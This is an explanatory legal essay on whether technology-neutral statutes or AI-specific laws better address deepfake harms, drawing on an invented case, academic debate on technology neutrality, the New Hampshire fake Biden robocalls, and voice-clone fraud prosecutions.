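# Technology-neutral statutes and AI-specific laws for harms from generative models

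## Two ways to write a law against the same harm

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It can produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did or said. People have used deepfakes to steal money, damage reputations, make pornography of people who never posed for it and mislead voters. These wrongs are all older than the software, and most legal systems already had some rule against most of them, but legislatures have still written new rules. American state lawmakers introduced more than 300 bills on deepfakes in their 2024 sessions alone and enacted several dozen, according to *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University.

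A technology-neutral law defines an offence or a duty by the harm or the conduct, whatever tool the offender used. An AI-specific law applies only to content made with AI or similar software, or only to those who supply such software. Mixed laws define a harm in general terms and add a clause or an offence for synthetic content.

### From neutral to AI-specific

England's Fraud Act 2006 is close to technology-neutral. Anyone who "dishonestly makes a false representation", intending by doing so to gain something or to cause someone a loss, commits fraud. The offence does not depend on how the representation is produced, so it covers both a forged letter and a cloned voice on the telephone. A later subsection also treats a lie submitted to an automated system as a representation, so a thief who deceives a payment terminal cannot argue that no human heard the lie.

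Iowa took a middle course in 2024. Its House File 2240, one of the bills that Ball lists, concerns harassment by publishing a nude or sexual image "altered to falsely depict another person". Harassment was already an offence in Iowa, and the bill extended it to fabricated images. The wording fits images made with an ordinary photo editor as well as those made with a generative model, so Iowa's approach is closer to England's than the term "deepfake law" would suggest.

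Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), also enacted in 2024, contains a clause at the other end of the range. It allows a civil suit against anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. The clause targets suppliers and covers "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device", without using the words "artificial intelligence". The labels fit clauses better than whole statutes, since a single act can contain clauses of all three kinds.

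### One clone, four harms

In an invented case, Norma Pell, the elected treasurer of an American county, is running for re-election. A man she once fired downloads an hour of video from the county's website and uses a commercial AI service to make a convincing copy of her face and voice. He uses the copy in four ways. Posing as her on a video call, he orders a junior clerk to wire $180,000 to an account he controls. He posts a clip in which she appears to admit taking bribes. He makes a nude picture of her and sends it around the office. Two days before the vote, he releases a recording in which she appears to quit the race.

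American general law has something to offer against each act, though much more against some than others.

| Use of the clone | General law that may apply | The user | The platform that carried it | The model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money | Wire fraud, theft by deception, identity theft | Liable on proof that he meant to deceive | Section 230 blocks most civil claims; a prosecutor would need to prove knowing help | Liable for knowing help; otherwise a negligence or product-liability claim |
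| Accusing her of a crime | Defamation | Liable if he knew the clip was false or recklessly ignored the risk | Section 230 blocks most claims | Weak claim if the user wrote the script, stronger if the model invented the accusation |
| Showing her naked | Harassment, stalking, extortion if he makes threats, privacy claims, intimate-image laws that cover fakes | Depends heavily on the state | Section 230 blocks most state-law claims | General law seldom reaches it |
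| Swaying the election | Rules on voter suppression and on automated calls; defamation if the words harm her name | Liable if he misleads people about how to vote or breaks calling rules; otherwise doubtful | Section 230 blocks most civil claims | General law seldom reaches it |

The fraud is the easy case because a prosecutor has to prove the lie, the intent and the money, and the cloning is only evidence of the lie. Ball notes that authorities charged suspects under existing law in many of the best-known deepfake incidents.

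Pell's likeness is harder to protect under general laws. The American states that protect likeness do so through a right of privacy (against intrusion into one's private affairs) and a right of publicity (control over the public use of one's identity). Ball's survey found that some states recognise neither right and that some protect only certain classes of people, such as public figures. Many allow a suit only if the misuse was commercial, and some leave out the voice. Pell's enemy is not selling anything, so in many states she would have no publicity claim. Ball also found that some older statutes are too broad. They allow a suit without malicious intent, or over content that merely resembles someone, so a harmless impressionist could be sued.

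### The argument over technology neutrality

Lawyers debated whether the internet needed its own laws long before they asked the same about generative AI. The classic case for general rules is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), based on a talk that Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, gave at a University of Chicago symposium. Courts decide many cases about horse sales, horse racing, prizes at horse shows and people kicked by horses. Easterbrook thought a student who read only those cases would learn little about contracts or torts, and that a "law of cyberspace" would be just as shallow. He also argued that lawyers' beliefs about computers are "highly likely to be false", so rules tailored to their predictions will probably be wrong too.

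Easterbrook was discussing copyright, but his claim that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance" applies directly to Pell's case. If copying gets cheaper, more people will break the law, and he suggested giving prosecutors more resources in response. On this view, a state facing cheaper forgery needs more fraud investigators rather than a new crime of AI fraud. He did want legislators to clarify unclear rules and to create property rights where none existed. By that reasoning, a state that gives Pell no right in her own voice could create one for everybody without mentioning AI.

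Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour, alongside social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. In his best example, a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to minors is easy to apply. A website operator in 1999 could not see visitors, so the same ban was hard to apply online. A legislature can adapt the law to such a difference in the environment, or use law to change the environment. A familiar voice used to help Pell's clerk check who was speaking, as a child's height helps a shopkeeper judge age. Cloning has removed that check, and a rule requiring cloning services to verify consent would be an attempt to restore some of it.

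Lessig and Easterbrook do disagree about cost. Code had made bulk email almost free (Lessig gave a price of $100 for ten million addresses), and Lessig favoured laws that would make spam expensive again, such as a duty to label it. Easterbrook's answer of more policing is persuasive when the police can find the offender and a court can undo the damage, as with many frauds. It is much less convincing for a nude image that a stranger makes in a minute and that spreads to a dozen sites by evening.

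*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that supporters of neutrality used the term in several divergent senses. They could mean, for instance, that a statute should last or that it should not hinder new products. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) points out that these aims conflict, because the first favours extending a law to new things and the second favours restricting it. A review of Reed's later work in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of online fraud. The older English law was awkward to apply because an online fraudster rarely knows what the victim is thinking. The Fraud Act 2006 solved the problem by making the offence depend on the fraudster's intention alone. The most successful neutral statute in this field was therefore a correction to older law, and it took a funded law reform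 body to carry it out.

Neutral drafting also creates uncertainty. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, observe that a company can easily follow a rule that requires a given component, but may have to guess how to satisfy a rule that prescribes only a result. Some regulators therefore state the result and give examples of technologies that achieve it. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, proposes a similar compromise for legislation generally, which is that laws should abstract from particular technologies as far as they can while remaining both durable and certain. Koops in effect argues for mixed laws, since legislators can combine abstract rules with concrete ones that they review from time to time.

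*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, lists reasons a new technology may need a new law, which Ojanen summarises. Legislators may want to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity itself. It may be unclear how existing law classifies the activity. Existing law may also cover too much or too little, or may have become obsolete. In Pell's case, a court might doubt whether a synthetic nude is an image "of" her, which is a problem of classification. A publicity statute confined to advertising covers too little. None of these reasons applies to the wire transfer. The checklist is more useful than a general preference for or against neutrality because legislators can use it to reach different answers for the four uses of one clone.

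Writers on surveillance and copyright made the case against neutrality. Paul Ohm argued in 2010 for technology-specific surveillance laws because they go out of date. Updating them forces legislatures to debate them again in public, whereas vague, durable laws leave the decisions to agencies and courts. Forty years of experience with the main US communications privacy statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986, have led others to the opposite view. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, describes the gaps that technological change has exposed in the act and calls for neutral rules. Ohm's argument depends on legislatures updating outdated laws, but Congress has left gaps in communications privacy law open for a long time.

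In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), Brad Greenberg criticised the technology-neutral wording of the US Copyright Act, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Greenberg argued that Congress cannot foresee the drawbacks of applying an old rule to a new technology, and that broad wording leaves many cases uncertain, which legislators neglect because they think the statute needs no updating. Judges then draw technological distinctions themselves. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds of liability, partly because the systems differed in design. Greenberg also argued that treating old and new technologies alike can favour businesses that grew up with the old ones. Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) accepted most of this criticism but rejected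 narrow technological categories as the solution. A statute with many such categories is uncertain at the boundary of each, and people with a genuine grievance may have to wait for an agency to decide which one applies. This objection is strong for deepfakes, because a single product may clone a voice, edit a photograph and write the script.

The best argument that AI itself changes the answer rests on three facts. One person can now produce forgeries in bulk, the work takes almost no skill or money, and responsibility is spread over a model's maker, the firm that built an app on it, the user and the platform. Suing one user at a time may therefore be hopeless, particularly when the user is anonymous. Ball replies that there had been fewer forgeries than experts predicted, since by one industry count deepfakes rose from 0.2 per cent of online fraud in 2022 to 2.6 per cent in 2023. The share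 was small, but it had grown thirteenfold in a year, and figures that old are weak evidence about the tools of 2026. Ball's practical objection, which holds up better, is that almost every generative model exists to make believable content, so "primary purpose" is a poor way to pick out the dangerous ones. Ball argues that the law should pursue people who distribute deepfakes with provable malice.

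The EU's experience supports both approaches. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. After the release of ChatGPT, which was not built for one specific use, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. France, Germany and Italy had objected that this would regulate the technology itself. Ojanen concludes that the Act would have been badly out of date without the addition, and that whether a specific clause widens or narrows a law's reach is what matters. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, are more skeptical of rules for models. A regulator who looks only at a general-purpose model can measure its size and computing power, which are poor guides to the harm any one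 application will do. They recommend regulating uses and impacts, along the whole chain of those who contribute to the risk.

Their objection is much weaker for a nudification tool, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Such a tool has one use, so a legislator need not predict what else people might do with it. The case for an AI-specific rule is stronger there than for the general model that cloned Pell's voice.

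### The First Amendment and Section 230

Most of the decided cases are American, and in the United States a law against deepfakes usually restricts speech. The First Amendment protects speech from both Congress and the states, with some long-standing exceptions. Fraud is one, so Pell's enemy cannot defend the wire transfer as free expression. Others include defamation, perjury, true threats, obscenity and speech that forms part of a crime.

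False speech is not in itself an exception to First Amendment protection. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a 2007 meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three. Four justices rejected any general exception for false statements and thought the government could counter such lies with the truth, for example by publishing a database of medal winners. Justices Breyer and Kagan reached the same result under a less strict test, noting that valid laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm or apply only where harm is especially likely. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that punishes the lie only if the speaker intends to obtain money or some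 other tangible benefit.

That second statute resembles a fraud law, which may be why the forged resignation is the hardest of the four cases. Nobody in that case pays anything, and the harm is to an electorate. Ball expects Americans to keep their right to make false statements in public, with or without generative AI.

A speech law is content-based if its application depends on the subject or message of the speech. A ban on deepfakes of candidates is content-based because an official has to look at what a video depicts to apply it. Outside the traditional exceptions, courts normally subject such a law to strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Most laws fail this test. A law can fail by being under-inclusive, that is, by leaving alone other speech that does the same damage. In *Brown v. Entertainment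 Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not restricted violent books, cartoons and films.

An election law that covers only AI invites the same complaint, since it would punish an AI imitation of Pell but not one by a skilled mimic. Widening the law to every lie about a candidate would conflict with *Alvarez* and make the law over-inclusive, because it would also cover speech that does no relevant harm, usually satire. Fixing one defect can easily worsen the other, so neutral wording does not guarantee that a law will survive in court.

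Liability then depends largely on the mental state requirement, meaning the knowledge, intent, recklessness or negligence that someone must prove to hold another person liable. Fraud requires an intent to deceive. As a public official, Pell can win a defamation case over her official conduct only by proving "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. She need not prove ill will. A private citizen generally needs to prove only negligence. Strict liability would require no proof of fault. Software has no intentions for a court to examine, so when a model generates a false accusation that nobody requested, the claimant must prove that a person or company had the required mental state.

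Platforms have a further defence in Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If Pell sues the site that hosts the bribery clip, the site will normally win, even if it ignored her complaints. The defence does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or certain sex-trafficking claims, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property.

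A model's maker has a weaker claim to the statute's protection than a host does. The statute excludes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, and a generative model composes its output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that such output would not be protected. A maker can still argue that the user supplied the script and the photographs. That argument applies fairly well to Pell's case but hardly at all to a chatbot that libels her unprompted.

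### Three tests

Durability is how well a law keeps applying as technology changes, and how likely it is to survive court challenges and the proposals in Congress to override state AI laws. A law can do well on one of these and badly on the other. A clause that names today's software may be obsolete in three years. A broadly worded ban on election lies would never become obsolete, but courts might strike it down within a month.

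An enforcement gap is harm that has no remedy, either because no law covers it or because the law that does cannot be enforced against the person responsible. Pell could meet both kinds. Her state may have no offence that covers a fabricated nude. It certainly has one that covers the theft, but that will not help her county much if the thief is in another country and the money is gone.

A chilling effect occurs when people or companies hold back lawful speech for fear of liability. If a local comedian makes an obvious deepfake of Pell singing about potholes, the comedian may have an excellent defence and still decide that the video is not worth a lawyer's fees. A platform has even less reason to keep the video up if it faces penalties for leaving deepfakes up but none for taking jokes down.

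## Impersonation: the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire

The last of the four uses of Norma Pell's clone, a forged recording released just before a vote, closely resembles a real case. On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call from what sounded like President Joe Biden, telling them not to vote on Tuesday. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, was behind the calls. Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. State prosecutors, a federal regulator and private plaintiffs all pursued Kramer, and none of the statutes they used mentions AI.

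### The calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, interviewed Kramer and obtained his emails. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI software. The magician made the recording with a voice-cloning service from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid him $150.

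The voice in the recording complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in their primary. It called this "a bunch of malarkey," a phrase Kramer chose because people associate it with Biden. It then told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and said that voting on Tuesday would only help to elect Donald Trump. In fact, a New Hampshire voter who takes part in the primary can still vote in November.

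Kramer also wanted the calls to display a local number, because people are more likely to answer local calls. He found one in the federal filings of a group urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. The number belonged to the household of the group's treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. A robocall firm called Voice Broadcasting added a closing line in another voice, telling listeners to call the same number to opt out of further calls. It then placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation. Strangers began calling Sullivan while she was out at dinner.

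An industry group that tracks illegal robocalls traced the calls, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could. The group started from Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put the calls on the network. Lingo named Life as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

### The criminal trial

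New Hampshire charged Kramer with two kinds of offence. Its voter-suppression law makes it a felony to knowingly try to deter someone from voting by using deceptive or misleading information. A separate misdemeanour covers a caller who falsely claims to be a candidate. Prosecutors in several counties brought charges, which were tried together in Belknap County. Kramer faced 11 counts of each offence, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Each felony carried a maximum sentence of seven years and each misdemeanour one year, so he could in theory have received 88 years.

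In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count, though he had never denied ordering the calls. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the defence relied largely on a dispute within the Democratic Party. At Biden's request, the party's national committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar. The state voted early anyway, and Biden won on write-in votes without campaigning there or putting his name on the ballot. Kramer's lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, and that the suppression law therefore did not apply. They answered the impersonation charges by pointing out that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary.

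Kramer testified that he meant the calls as a warning. He said that clients and colleagues were using AI in campaigns, that nobody was regulating it, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it, which he recalled thinking would be his "one good deed this year."

Ramer wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence. That is a fair guess, but criminal juries do not explain their verdicts. Some jurors may have accepted the straw-poll argument, while others may have believed Kramer about his motive or thought that decades in prison was far too much for a stunt.

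### The FCC's fine

The FCC relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which did not require it to prove anything about candidates or elections. The Act makes it unlawful to cause a caller-ID service to "knowingly transmit misleading or inaccurate caller identification information" with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The false caller ID was simple to prove, since Kramer had picked Sullivan's number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to display it. On intent, the agency found that he meant to trick voters out of voting and to burden Sullivan with calls from confused strangers. The Act does not require a fraud to succeed, so the FCC did not have to show that anyone was deceived.

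The violation was the false caller-ID number. The FCC noted that a caller-ID offence does not depend on the call's content, so the cloned voice counted only as evidence of intent and as a reason for a larger penalty. The agency started from its usual $1,000 a call, doubled it for egregious conduct, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked individually, for a total of $6 million. For all 9,581 calls, the penalty would have been about $19 million at the same rate, or about $135 million at the legal maximum at the time, $14,067 a call.

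Kramer never contested the fine, but he told Ramer after the trial that he would not pay it, and he may never have to. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such fines without a jury because the fines are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), someone who ignores an FCC fine owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and wins a fresh jury trial, in which the agency's findings have no effect. No interest builds up in the meantime. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is September 2029.

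Such a trial would probably go better for the government than the one in Belknap County, because the displayed number was false regardless of whether the primary counted or Biden was a candidate. The government would still have to prove intent, which Kramer could contest by telling a second jury about his New Year's resolution.

 The government would still have to prove intent, and Kramer could tell a second jury about his New Year's resolution.

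The FCC had an easier time collecting from Lingo than from Kramer, because a carrier that depends on the agency's goodwill has more reason to pay than a lone consultant. Carriers attach a digital signature to each call to vouch for the number it displays, and Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine. In August 2024, Lingo settled for $1 million and promised stricter checks on its customers.

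### A phrase from 1991

Inside Global Tech (2024), a technology law blog, pointed out that the FCC charged neither Kramer nor Lingo under the better-known robocall statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991. Congress wrote the TCPA decades before anyone could clone a president's voice for $150. It forbids calls to a home that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called, unless an exemption applies. A similar rule covers calls to mobile phones.

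On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that the phrase covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices". The FCC's news release (2024) overstated the change by announcing that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling put cloned voices under the existing consent rule, so a caller with the listener's consent may still use one. The ruling also covers a live operator who speaks through software that produces someone else's voice.

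The ruling kept an old statute usable without a vote in Congress, but it now carries less weight in court. Many judges had treated the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding because the Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about whether a junk fax that arrives through an online service reaches a "telephone facsimile machine". The FCC had said it does not. SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* reports that the Court held, by six votes to three, that trial courts must decide for themselves what the statute means, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect". The law firm Reed Smith noted that the Court's rule does not include the word "deference".

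A robocaller can therefore ask a judge to reject the FCC's 2024 ruling. That argument would fail for a call like Kramer's, because he played a recording, and "prerecorded" covers recordings however the voice was made. An AI agent that composes its replies during the call isn't playing a recording, so a plaintiff would have to rely on "artificial", which fits a synthetic voice well in ordinary English. The outcome is less certain when a live operator speaks in a cloned voice. A judge could decide that a person who is talking live has not used an artificial voice, and the FCC could no longer settle the question.

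The FCC can also loosen its own rules. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political callers use artificial voices on mobile phones without consent. The group's president told ABC News that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update (*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Opponents cited the New Hampshire calls. An FCC spokesperson said there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

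### The voters' lawsuit

In March 2024, the League of Women Voters (a civic group that encourages people to vote), its New Hampshire branch, and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer, Lingo, Life, and Voice Broadcasting in federal court. They did not sue ElevenLabs or the magician.

The three companies settled. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025, and a judge approved an agreement with the other two, Life and Voice Broadcasting, on 23 May. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), the two companies paid no damages but agreed to get a signed statement for every caller-ID number that a client wants to display and to have an employee listen to each recording before the calls go out. If a client uses a spoofed number or a threatening message, they must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's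 future business and alert the authorities. A breach would be contempt of court. These checks could stop a scheme like Kramer's before anyone hears the message, whereas fines and prison sentences come after the calls.

Kramer never appeared, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, in which a court treats the facts they allege as true. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended judgment against him on all four claims in a *Report and Recommendation* dated 17 October 2025. His acquittal did not prevent this, because a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

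The most ambitious claim relied on Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids even attempts to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" people over voting. The section could therefore apply even though all three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. It is harder to say whether a lie about saving one's vote amounts to intimidation. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), which filed a brief against the League's position, said the claim tried to turn a provision aimed at "racist political violence" against political expression. The court had ruled at an earlier stage, over the companies' objections, that the call could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce. Judges also disagree about whether private citizens may sue under the section, and Saint-Marc assumed that they may without deciding the question.

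The other claims needed less interpretation. Kramer was liable under the TCPA for a prerecorded call made without consent, even though his contractors dialled it. Saint-Marc relied on the text of the Act and did not cite the FCC's ruling on AI. One New Hampshire election law requires a recorded political message to disclose who paid for it and on whose behalf it is made. Another forbids knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a political call, which Kramer did with both the voice and the number.

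No one objected to the report, and District Judge Steven McAuliffe approved it on 20 November (*Order*, 2025). The judgment, which the League called a critical precedent, is a weak one on the Voting Rights Act because no defendant argued the other side at the end and the court left open whether private parties can sue under the Act.

The judgment also bars Kramer, nationwide, from running robocall schemes that intimidate voters and from faking caller ID on election calls. Another clause bans automated election calls with a recording "convincingly altered or manipulated" to make someone appear to say something they didn't, without their consent. The clause doesn't mention AI, but it depends on the TCPA's definition of an automatic dialling system, which has kept up with technology much less well than the statute's phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice".

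The same statutes can produce trivial or ruinous damages. The TCPA provides $500 for each unlawful call, and the two state laws provide $1,000 each. The court tripled the resulting $2,500 per voter to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. If every recipient got one call and could prove the same claims, the totals would be as follows.

| Recipients who sue | TCPA only | TCPA only, tripled | TCPA and both state laws, tripled |
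|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the actual plaintiffs) | $1,500 | $4,500 | $22,500 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $7,500,000 |
| 9,581 (every call placed) | $4,790,500 | $14,371,500 | $71,857,500 |

The court awarded $22,500 in all. Unlike the FCC's $6 million, that sum is a binding debt.

### A gap in the law or a failure of proof

Kramer's lawyers could have made the same two legal arguments if he had hired an impressionist instead of using AI to clone Biden's voice. His acquittal is therefore poor evidence that general laws are inadequate for cloned voices.

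The impersonation charge exposed an old gap in the law. Legislators had written the offence around candidates, presumably without picturing a sitting president winning as a write-in in a primary that his own party had disowned. An offence of impersonating any real person to mislead voters would close the gap without mentioning software. The state's civil law on the origin of political calls already comes close to that, and it applied to Kramer.

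The suppression charge looks more like an ordinary failure of proof. Its wording covers a misleading call that discourages voting, so the dispute was over the primary's status and Kramer's intent. The evidence of his intent is mixed. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and expected her to "blow it up", which supports his claim that the calls were meant as a public warning. But the morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news article with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician has said that Kramer asked for their emails to be deleted. Kramer also stayed hidden for five weeks, which someone staging a warning would have little reason to do. The script was ambiguous too. "Save your vote" suggests that voting in the primary would use up a person's only vote, which is false, but the claim that voting on Tuesday would help Trump is a political opinion.

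Supporters of AI-specific laws can reasonably reply that an offence defined by its effect on an election leaves room for arguments about what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate. A rule about the fake itself could avoid both arguments.

New Hampshire passed two such laws in 2024, too late to apply to Kramer. House Bill 1596 requires a disclosure on deceptive political deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. Kramer's calls had no disclosure, so they appear to clearly violate its terms, though his lawyers could have argued again that Biden was not a candidate and the primary was not a real election. Bans on election deepfakes in other states have also faced First Amendment challenges.

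House Bill 1432 made it a felony to create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person for certain harmful purposes, such as harassing or defaming that person or damaging their reputation. This charge would not have depended on whether Biden was a candidate or on the status of the primary. But prosecutors would have had to prove that Kramer meant to harm Biden, although he was trying to influence voters. A jury that believed he was trying to warn the public about AI could have acquitted him of this charge too.

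## Fraud with cloned voices and faces

Kramer's jury had to decide whether an unofficial primary was an election and what Kramer, who said he wanted to warn the public, actually intended. Fraud trials raise fewer such questions because the defendant has usually taken somebody's money. General fraud statutes usually cover what the thief did, and the much harder problems are finding the thief and recovering the money.

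### What a prosecutor has to prove

Wire fraud, a federal crime since 1952, is the usual American charge for cheating people by telephone or online. The US Department of Justice's *941. 18 U.S.C. 1343—Elements of Wire Fraud*, part of an older manual for prosecutors, lists four elements: the defendant devised or joined a scheme to cheat someone out of money, the defendant meant to defraud, it was reasonably foreseeable that the scheme would involve interstate wire communications, and it did involve them. The lie must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the person who hears it. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, a deceitful half-truth can be enough.

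The Fraud Act's offence of false representation requires dishonesty, an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and knowledge that the statement "is, or might be" untrue or misleading. Someone who strongly suspects that a recording is fake but dishonestly uses it to get money is therefore guilty. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a phishing email that asks for bank details in a bank's name. The sender commits the offence by sending the email, and by the same reasoning a caller who uses a cloned voice commits it even if the listener hangs up.

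Neither offence depends on how the defendant produced the lie. Both require an aim involving money or other property, so they would cover the fake video call from Norma Pell's clone but not the fake resignation.

### Two convictions in 2026

David Sanchez, a Florida man, targeted the organisers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that attracts buyers mostly through jokes and celebrity. According to the US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), he opened accounts that appeared to belong to N3ON, a popular online streamer, and posed as both N3ON and N3ON's representative. He signed agreements in the streamer's name and sent an AI-generated recording of N3ON's voice confirming the deal. The organisers transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft.

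The federal aggravated identity theft statute already does much of what supporters of AI-specific penalties want. It adds a mandatory two years in prison when someone uses another person's "means of identification" while committing wire fraud or certain other felonies. The two years run after any other sentence and make up about half of Sanchez's 47 months. Since 1998 the federal definition of a means of identification has included a "voice print". A cloned voice may not qualify, but N3ON's name on the agreements was enough. A human mimic who signed the same papers would face the same two years, but a thief who invented a face would not, because the Supreme Court held in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) that the defendant must know the identity belongs to a real person.

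Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI without impersonating anyone famous. He set up thousands of accounts that played his songs around the clock. Streaming services divide their revenue by play counts, so fake plays take money from other musicians. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Smith used AI to make hundreds of thousands of tracks and spread the plays among them, because a service would have noticed an obscure song with millions of plays. In a 2017 calculation quoted in his indictment, he assumed that 1,040 accounts would each play 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, that came to about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

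Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On 6 October he was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Smith also agreed to give up about $8 million. His lawyers argued that he had barely affected other musicians and that the publicity was deterrent enough, while industry groups replied that streaming fraudsters saw little legal risk. According to Cooke, the judge's remarks concerned the length of the scheme and the millions stolen. The songs were real recordings that Smith could lawfully have uploaded, but he falsely claimed that people were listening to them.

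The press release about Smith called his software "super intelligence technology". Seven weeks later, another office of the same department called Sanchez's voice cloner "artificial intelligence". A legislator who names the tool in a fraud statute has to choose a term that will outlast such changes in wording, which the drafters of the wire fraud statute never had to do.

### The Arup theft

The best-known deepfake fraud has produced no reported conviction. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call in which all the other participants, including the apparent chief financial officer and several colleagues, were fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the thieves had built the likenesses from video and audio they found on YouTube.

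The employee had been suspicious at first, but the familiar faces reassured him. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the false finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it in a hurry. Police concluded that the thieves had generated the video of this speech. The thieves also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more convincing. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or $25.6 million according to Fortune (2024). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Dezeen, a design magazine, reported that police had still made no arrests when Arup confirmed that it was the victim.

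Hong Kong's Theft Ordinance already covered this kind of fraud. It punishes fraud by "any deceit" with up to 14 years in prison. In 2024 the security chief told legislators that Hong Kong had seen three deepfake video scams since the previous year and that police had solved one, The Standard reported. Police had arrested nine people for conspiracy to defraud, over online loan applications made with face-swapping software. That case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of Arup's loss.

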